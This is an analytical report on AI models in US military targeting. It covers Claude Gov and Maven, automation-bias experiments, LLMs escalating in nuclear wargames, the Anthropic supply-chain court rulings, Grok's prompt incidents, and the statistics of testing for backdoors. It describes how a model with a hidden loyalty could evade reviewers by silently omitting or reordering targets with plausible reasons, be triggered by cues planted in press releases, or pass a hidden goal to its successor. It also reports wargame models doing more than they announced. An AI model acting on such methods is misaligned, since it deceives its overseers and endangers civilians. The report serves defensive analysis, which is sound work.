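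Officials have confirmed much less about Claude's part in military operations than newspapers have reported. The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. On March 11, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that American forces were using a "variety" of AI tools to sift data and that humans always made the final decision to strike. He did not name the tools, as Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* pointed out.

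Under Secretary Emil Michael has said that the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on one AI vendor. On its classified networks, that vendor was Anthropic. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that Palantir's products were integrated with Anthropic's. These remarks indicate that Claude was in Palantir's software on the Pentagon's classified networks as the war began, but they do not identify any task it performed.

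The rest comes from press reports that rely on unnamed sources. According to Futurism's *Killer Claude*, The Wall Street Journal first reported that the military was using Claude against Iran, hours after the White House had banned the product. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) summarized a later Washington Post story on Claude's place in Maven. On March 5, George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not clarified how it was using the model. Even less is public about Claude's role in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, early in 2026. CSIS could add only that Claude was reportedly used through an unspecified Palantir system. It might have searched intercepted messages or edited a briefing.

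According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, so ten officers sharing the approvals evenly around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each. But nobody outside the military knows how long the reviews took, and staff prepare much of a target list before a war begins.

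Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time available for review was "exceedingly small". He may be right, but a similar claim about Lavender, an Israeli AI system, gives reason for caution. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review Lavender's targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says this is probably incorrect and attributes the controversial strikes to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

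An American missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab on the first day shows how an error can get past every reviewer. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Defense One gives a total of 175. Defense One, citing the New York Times, reported the Pentagon's preliminary finding that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change, so the school went onto the target list. Defense One inferred that targeting had moved too fast for staff to check the entry against other imagery. The Pentagon had not published its full findings by late November.

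Nobody has shown that Claude contributed to the error, and an outdated database entry would have been enough to cause it. The entry had been wrong for at least ten years, and the no-strike list exists to catch that kind of mistake. A hidden fault in a model would be harder to find, because the model could give a false or slanted answer once and a correct one when an investigator repeated the question.

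### The rule on human judgment

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment." According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary, the people who authorize or operate the weapons it covers must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the weapons must have been shown to work reliably under realistic conditions. The directive sets no minimum time for a review and does not require the reviewer to have a second source.

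The directive also applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and software that only advises is not obviously a weapon system. An officer who reads Maven's recommendation and then sends an ordinary aircraft has clearly exercised human judgment. A language model could therefore influence the choice of every target in a campaign without having to pass the directive's tests. The version Rozouvan describes, in which approval on a phone sets off the rest of the sequence, comes closer to what the directive covers.

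On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon in a memorandum, NSPM-11, to update the directive within 90 days, or by September 3. The aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text since.

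In Congress, by contrast, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate committee's approval. But a person with full authority over a strike can still know only what the software has shown them about the target.

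### How people treat a machine's advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for undue trust in a machine's advice. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission).

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military experiment on automation bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds, in each of which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether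 they described the adviser as well tested and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of a change was about 20 percent among people who knew the least about AI, 25 percent among those with a modest background in it, and 16 percent among those who knew the most. The researchers took this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

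These figures measure influence more than misplaced trust, since changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. The participants also had little skill at the task. During practice, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five on two-choice questions, where random guessing would average 2.5. A trained analyst has better reasons to stick to a first judgment.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated members of the original sample who were 25 or younger. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent right in practice against 52 percent. They followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, compared with 9 percent for the public.

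Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could make this error. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets failed to reject about one wrong recommendation in twelve, even though the screen showed enough evidence to do so. Two such reviewers would both fail to reject about one in 144 if their mistakes were independent, but the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent if both reviewers read the same summary.

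The cadets also gave more weight to an adviser that had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training". They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of those trials, compared with 4.6 percent when the adviser was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favor, and it is sensible behavior for officers. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the well-tested adviser deserved no extra trust. Officers with the same habit would also give more weight to a compromised model that had passed the government's tests. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research, which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is almost always right.

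Telling officers to distrust the machine is not a solution either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane.

Every participant in the experiment saw the aircraft and answered before the advice came, so Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, which matter most here. A Maven user may have no first answer of their own, because the software has already selected what to show them.

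### Nuclear crises played by language models

Language models may also advise on decisions much larger than a single strike. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale that went up to 1,000, with the use of tactical nuclear weapons starting at 450, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

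Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Gemini was the only model to deliberately choose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. The models could also make any of eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly.

Two of the results bear on whether officials could trust such a model as an adviser. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low stakes, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2 looked almost passive in games without a deadline, where its median peak of escalation was 175, but in games with a deadline the median was 900. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only on open-ended crises would have badly misjudged it, even though nobody had planted a hidden loyalty in the model.

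The game was small, the models played leaders rather than advising them, and newer models have since replaced them. Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with a particular scenario, so the scenario may explain part of the change. For a leader considering a model as an adviser, the missing concessions seem to me the more useful result. A model with this habit might give a president a list of options that includes no concession, even though every option on it could be sound.

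Payne noticed the gap because he had written the full list of options and could count the ones that went unused. An official who sees only the adviser's list has no full list to compare it with.

### An adviser that leaves things out

A hypothetical example shows how little the approving officer might see. A targeting staff receives 1,000 candidate targets a day. A language model is meant to put the best 200 on the officer's list and file the rest, but it has a hidden loyalty to someone with a stake in a certain port. Each day it files away ten candidates near the port that belonged on the list, one percent of the day's total, and replaces them with ten slightly worse targets from elsewhere.

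The officer sees 200 real targets with accurate coordinates and good reasons for striking each one. More time with the list would not help, because nothing on it is false. An officer who already knew that the port mattered might wonder why it was missing, but anyone else would have to look for evidence of the omission in the 800 files that the model set aside.

Suppose that a reviewer pulls 20 of those files at random every day. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is

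1 − (790/800 × 789/799 × … × 771/781) ≈ 0.22.

Over ten days, the chance that the reviewer sees a wrongly rejected file rises to about 92 percent. But the reviewer also has to recognize the mistake, and the model will have attached a plausible reason for the rejection. If the reviewer recognizes the mistake one time in ten, the daily chance of discovery drops to about 2.5 percent, and the cumulative chance takes about four weeks to reach 50 percent. In the Iran war, most of the first 13,000 targets fell within the first four weeks.

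Detection is much less likely if the model needs to distort only one decision. A single missing target has a 20 in 800 chance of being in that day's sample and a one in ten chance of being recognized if sampled, so the overall chance of catching it is one in 400.

Reordering targets leaves even less evidence. If the officer has time for only the first 50 targets, moving one from 45th place to 60th keeps it out of that day's strikes, even though it stays on the list. A reviewer who objected would be arguing about priorities, and honest analysts disagree about those too.

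### Logs, second sources and results on the ground

The example is unfair to the military in one respect, since a targeting staff has more information than one officer with one list. If the Pentagon keeps records of the model's inputs and outputs, investigators can run the same candidates through another company's model and compare the results. Ordinary disagreements between models would be scattered across the map, but in the example they would cluster around one port, with 70 of them after a week. Intelligence officers who had never seen the target list would also report that ships were still using the port.

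A long campaign also gives targets that were passed over a chance to resurface, because a staff running out of targets has good reason to go back through them. By July, Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources, whom O'Connor cites.

This reply is strong where the distortion is repeated, provided someone makes the comparison. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lay in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a human or a machine had decided. The record so far is mixed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI had reduced civilian harm in Somalia. The investigation came from outside the military and appeared in November 2026, nine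 years after Project Maven began.

The second source also has to be independent of the first. Two models from rival companies would both have put the Minab school on the list if they had read the same outdated database. Results on the ground also provide uneven evidence, because they come mostly from targets that were hit. The world learned about the school because a missile hit it, but a target that nobody strikes leaves no wreckage and prompts no inquiry.

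A check afterwards comes too late for a single decision that cannot be reversed. The staff would need a second team to build its own list from the raw reports before seeing the model's. That would take time and analysts, both of which the Pentagon adopted Maven to save.

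## Whether a developer can change a model after delivery: the Anthropic court record

In the targeting example, the model distorted its lists without outside instructions. In 2026, the Pentagon said it feared something more direct, that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a war. Anthropic brought two court cases, which produced the best public evidence of how much control a developer keeps over a model once the military has it. Judge Rita Lin decided the San Francisco case on August 27, and most of the detail comes from her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

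### Two limits and an ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers and supplied through partner companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret work. The Pentagon recorded no supply chain concern about the company before March 2, 2026.

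The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon insisted that all lawful uses be allowed. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted to.

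Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to give in. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier because someone might sabotage or manipulate its products. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits.

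Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that he had no legal power to order this boycott.

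### Two laws against sabotaged technology

Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. They overlap, but they differ in ways that mattered in court.

The older law is 10 U.S.C. § 3252. In 2010 Congress worried that a globalized technology industry was giving attackers a way into military networks. It defined the risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements".

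The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. It defines the risk as one that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. The definition does not mention an adversary. Most of the argument was over whether "manipulate" covers a supplier that openly tells its customer what its product will not do.

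Under either law, the secretary must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It filed both suits on March 9, one there and one in San Francisco.

### The Michael memorandum

The Pentagon's reasons filled four pages, which Michael wrote on March 2, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. He made three technical claims:

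- Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, in the middle of a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its limits.
- Claude could "drift", meaning that its performance could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.
- Claude was a black box under a hostile party's control and might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

The rest of the memorandum was about trust. Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on its limits, took the dispute to the press and asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that the approval role referred to a meeting on December 4, 2025, where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military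 operation. The executive had made the remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

A commander has good reason to dislike a contract that might require them to call a software company during a battle. But as long as the software kept working, the commander could ignore the contract and argue about it afterwards. Anthropic would have needed a technical means of reaching the software to stop it, and Michael did not identify one.

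### What Anthropic could reach

The evidence in San Francisco was that Anthropic's part in a military deployment ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. After that, it could not access the model, alter it or shut it down, and it could not see what military users typed. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the program could not block or change an answer. The two limits in the usage policy were therefore only promises. If an officer had asked Claude Gov for something the policy forbade, Anthropic could not have intervened and might never have found out.

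A delivered model also could not drift by itself. Its weights are set in training and stay fixed after delivery, so each new question changes only the input. Many models pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers without any change to the weights. A fixed model can become less useful as the world changes, because its training data does not cover later events such as a new war, but the developer does not cause this by adding data. According to the evidence, Anthropic cannot update Claude piece by piece like conventional software and has to train a new model to replace the old one entirely.

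The Pentagon and the cloud companies test a new model before it goes into use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behavior with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

All of this comes from Anthropic, chiefly from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Judge Lin treated the facts as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against them, not because an independent engineer had inspected the systems. Still, the Pentagon had access to the systems and a strong reason to look for a back door. Michael mentioned an audit of Anthropic's technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed to have found any. Its lawyers also used Ramasamy's description of the testing to support their own argument.

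### From remote control to poisoned updates

The government changed its account of the danger. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from new versions. By the summer, the government's lawyers were telling the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They said the concern was that Anthropic would supply an updated model secretly "poisoned" to follow the company's moral and policy judgments instead of the military's.

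Judge Lin thought the shift suggested that officials had decided first and looked for reasons later, and she may well have been right. But the revised fear is technically much sounder than the original, because a developer that cannot change a model after delivery still has complete control of it beforehand, and the buyer sees only the finished weights.

She answered the revised fear more narrowly than the one about remote access. She reasoned that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so a possible fault in a future version was no emergency. The government had also offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault. Anthropic was in the same position as other suppliers, many of which could slip unwanted functions into an update "if they wanted to". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

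Those points were enough to decide the case, because the government needs a reason to single out one company for designation. They are much less reassuring about frontier models in general. If Claude is no riskier than its competitors, they carry at least as much of this risk, and by September the Pentagon was running several of them on its classified networks. Judge Lin did not need to decide whether the tests would catch a carefully planted fault, and neither side gave her much evidence on it.

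### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. Much of her evidence came from government officials. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had listed its dealings with the press among his reasons for calling it a risk. Nothing in the record showed anyone at the Pentagon raising a supply chain concern before newspapers reported the dispute.

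Other government actions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying it.

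She also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in § 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts. The company had stated its terms openly, and the government had no "articulable basis" for expecting it to commit sabotage. She found that officials had denied the company notice and a chance to respond before acting, and that the record did not show what less intrusive measures they had considered. Anthropic lost only on its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and on some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

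One of the procedural errors would matter a great deal if a developer were actually compromised. The Pentagon's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before any designation. Michael, who runs research and engineering and was negotiating the contract at the time, assessed it instead. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization. The department's intelligence officials would be most likely to know if a developer's staff had secret ties to a foreign service or if an intruder had tampered with its training data. The record contains no assessment from them in the one case where the Pentagon has used this law against a frontier developer.

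Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. In the part of the order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judges accepted that Anthropic might suffer losses it could never recover, but they were unwilling to make the military keep dealing with an unwanted supplier during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on June 3, and that Anthropic filed a second petition.

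On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He started from Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. The company has blocked the model from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a statement of principles that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom".

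Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The recent dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed, and in his view the department did not have to wait to find out.

According to the San Francisco record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025, and Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign that the CDC had suspected malice. Claude Gov was a different model with fewer safeguards around it. The commercial version also has live safeguards that can sometimes intervene, so the refusals may not have come from the model's training. The CDC's experience is therefore rather weak evidence about Claude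 Gov, but it does show that a government agency can adopt a frontier model without knowing which parts of its own lawful work the model will decline.

The two courts also read the law differently. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, explains how the majority applied the law without any bad motive on Anthropic's part. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which requires deceit. The majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A supplier that openly builds a refusal into its product could therefore fall under the same definition as a spy who does so secretly.

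The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on regulating AI, and had given it prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Anthropic had told the court that it received the notice on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

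Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the passages CCIA quotes, she argued that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

Her objection is strong as a reading of the statute, given the words around "manipulate". The majority has the stronger practical argument, at least for weapons and operations, because a commander who needs a tool to work is equally harmed whether it fails through malice or principle. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit, described this as a matter of accountability. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, said in AFPI's response to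 Judge Lin's ruling that a company embedded in military systems cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements supported the opposite reading. By November 20 the court had not acted. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation but remains excluded under the other.

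### Neither law was written for misaligned AI

Both statutes assume that a person is behind the sabotage. That assumption fits a hidden loyalty, which someone must have planted, but not an AI that acquired its own goals by accident. If such a model slanted its answers and nobody at the developer knew, § 3252 would not apply because there would be no adversary. The Pentagon could perhaps argue under § 4713, following Katsas, that the developer "manipulated" the product by training it, regardless of the developer's intent. That argument would probably fail on Henderson's reading.

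The Pentagon can stop using a model without invoking either law, so the gap is smaller than it looks. It would mainly need one if it also wanted to keep the model out of its contractors' products, and Judge Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could do at least some of that.

The majority's reading could also make hidden faults harder to find. Katsas drew on Anthropic's own descriptions of how it trains Claude. A developer that publishes its model's principles and admits that the model will refuse some tasks has now supplied evidence for excluding it, which a competitor can avoid by saying less. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarized the company's complaint that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Firms might also respond by telling the Pentagon less about what they have trained into their models,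 which its testers need to know.

### What a developer can build in before delivery

The courts disagreed about the law and the government's motives, but they mostly considered different stages of a model's development and use. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no control over Claude Gov after delivery, while Judge Katsas relied on what the company does to Claude before delivery. Both can be right. If a developer is compromised, the stage before delivery is the one that matters, because a hidden loyalty would already be in the weights when the military receives them, and cutting off the developer's access would not remove it.

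Claude's constitution is a public and fairly benign example of how training can shape a model's behavior after delivery. Anthropic trained Claude to weigh a user's request against someone's privacy, and that tendency remains in the weights, so nobody at the company has to watch the conversation. The two limits in the contract were different because Anthropic could not enforce them technically. But a model trained to respect privacy might decline some surveillance work even if the contract allowed it, and an official could not learn which work by reading the contract.

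An executive who had planted a hidden loyalty in a model could trigger it after delivery without access to the military's network. If the military used the model to read foreign news, the executive could put a private cue in a press release, and the analysts' own software would carry it to the model. The executive could send messages this way but not receive them, and might never learn whether the cue had worked. A misaligned AI might not need a cue, since it could react to whatever it read about the situation.

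Static weights help investigators even when a model has slanted an answer only once. If the Pentagon has kept the weights, the full input and the random numbers used to choose the model's words, it can in principle reproduce the original answer, then vary the input to see what changes. It could do this months later, and the developer could not tamper with the evidence.

### Each replacement is another delivery

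Static weights offer protection only until the next model arrives. The replacement has entirely new weights, so the Pentagon has to establish trust in it almost from scratch.

The effect builds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new model has a 1 percent chance of carrying a hidden disposition that both the developer and the Pentagon miss. Three suppliers that each deliver four models a year send the military 12 models a year, or 36 in three years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 36 is faulty is

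1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.30.

If the Pentagon had instead kept one model from each supplier for the whole three years, the probability would have been about 3 percent.

This overstates the case for keeping the same models, because replacing a model also removes any fault it had. With three models in use at a time, the chance that at least one is faulty on a given day is about 3 percent under either policy. Frequent replacement makes it more likely that the military will use a faulty model at some point, but it will use each one for a shorter time. That is better if a compromised AI would need years to gain influence, and worse if a single decision would be enough.

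The chances are also unlikely to be independent. A developer reuses data and methods from one model to the next, so an intruder who corrupted the data once might affect several models in a row. If a model helped train its successor, it might deliberately pass on a hidden goal. In either case, replacing the model would not reliably remove the fault.

The Pentagon could keep a well-tested model for longer. In his memorandum, however, Hegseth asks for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Judge Lin is right that the Pentagon controls the timing, but this control protects the military only if officials are willing to wait before adopting a new model.

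### Copies and cloud services

Her findings apply to Claude Gov as the Pentagon had it in 2026, not to every government deployment of AI. When an agency uses an ordinary commercial service, the model usually stays on computers that the developer owns or controls, and the agency sends it questions over a network. The agency has no copy of the weights and may not notice if the developer replaces them.

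| What the developer can do | Claude Gov, on the undisputed evidence | A model that the developer runs in its own cloud |
|---|---|---|
| See the customer's prompts | No | Yes, unless the design prevents it |
| Block or alter a single answer | No | Yes |
| Switch the model off | No | Yes |
| Replace the model | Only with one that the Pentagon has tested and approved | Yes, at any time, unless the customer controls updates |
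| Influence answers through earlier training | Yes | Yes |

Who can change the weights and the software around them matters more than whether a model is delivered through the cloud. Claude Gov also went through cloud providers, but they were other companies, and Anthropic had no controls on their machines.

By that measure, the Pentagon may have accepted more outside control from OpenAI than it had from Anthropic. It reached its classified agreement with OpenAI on February 27, the day it broke with Anthropic, and OpenAI kept control of the classifiers that screen for forbidden uses. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that was later leaked to the press. Even if the classifiers do little to prevent misuse, they give OpenAI a continuing role that Anthropic did not have. If they can block a forbidden request, OpenAI might also be able to use them to block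 a permitted one during an operation, which was the danger Michael had described in his memorandum.

A developer that runs the model itself can also use its access to repair a fault within hours or withdraw a model that its researchers have begun to distrust. If the customer holds a static copy, the developer has to persuade the customer to act. But a cloud service makes the customer more dependent on the developer's honesty after something goes wrong, because the developer may have replaced the model that gave a suspicious answer by the time officials ask for it.

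## Whether a buyer's tests would find a hidden loyalty

A customer that keeps a model's weights can reproduce an answer months later, but someone has to suspect that answer first. In 2025, xAI's Grok repeatedly showed political faults in public, and the Pentagon bought it despite them. People caught those faults within hours, for reasons that would not apply to a carefully hidden loyalty.

### Grok's public faults

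Early on May 14, 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, when the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts.

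The antisemitic posts of July also followed a change to the prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that an instruction had encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and that xAI removed the instruction on July 8. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts". xAI presumably did not foresee how Grok would respond to the instruction.

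That same week, users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and the war in Gaza. xAI said the model did this to match its company's views, and changed the prompt to stop it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, probably refers to this case when it mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before some politically sensitive answers. If xAI's explanation is right, nobody planted the habit. It still gave Musk's opinions extra weight, which is much of what a planted loyalty would do.

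The Pentagon announced xAI's award on July 14, six days after the company removed the July instruction. In September Senator Warren asked Hegseth to justify the award, citing Grok's offensive output and Musk's access to government data as a presidential adviser. The award stood, and American forces used Grok in the Iran war. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, a story for The Hill, quoted a sworn statement in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited Grok with enabling the military to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

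He made the statement to help keep open an xAI data center near Memphis, which the NAACP accuses of illegal air pollution, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok. He did not explain what Grok had done for each target. But if he meant the first 96 hours of the war, the military was relying on Grok within about a week of the agreement that allowed it on classified systems. That would have left very little time to test it on those systems.

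Grok's faults were easy to find partly because xAI had put the model on a social network, where strangers could read and compare its posts. The faults were also obvious enough that people could recognize them without a baseline, as when the chatbot praised Hitler. At least in May and July, the cause was in written instructions that xAI's staff could read and delete. A hidden loyalty in the weights would leave no such instructions to find. If it appeared only in documents that intelligence analysts handle, the public would never see it, and the analysts would have no reason to think that a mild assessment should have been harsher.

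### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that a loyalty affects a model's output in 1 of every 100,000 situations, and that testers draw situations at random from the same mix that the model will meet in use. Any one test misses the behavior with a probability of 0.99999. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is

0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

The testers would see no sign of the loyalty about nine times in ten. A tester who initially put the chance of such a loyalty at 1 percent should still put it at about 0.9 percent after 10,000 clean results. At the five million requests a day assumed earlier for GenAI.mil's power users, the model would act on the loyalty about 50 times on its first day.

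Testers can run more tests. About 300,000 would give them a 95 percent chance that the behavior appears at least once, and a defense department can afford that many automated tests. Recognizing the behavior is harder. If the grader spots the slant in one of every ten slanted answers, the testers need 3 million tests for a 95 percent chance of catching it. If the grader also wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 1,000, those 3 million tests will produce about 3,000 false alarms and three correct detections.

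All of this assumes that the tests include the situation that matters, and a loyalty with a private cue might never appear in them.

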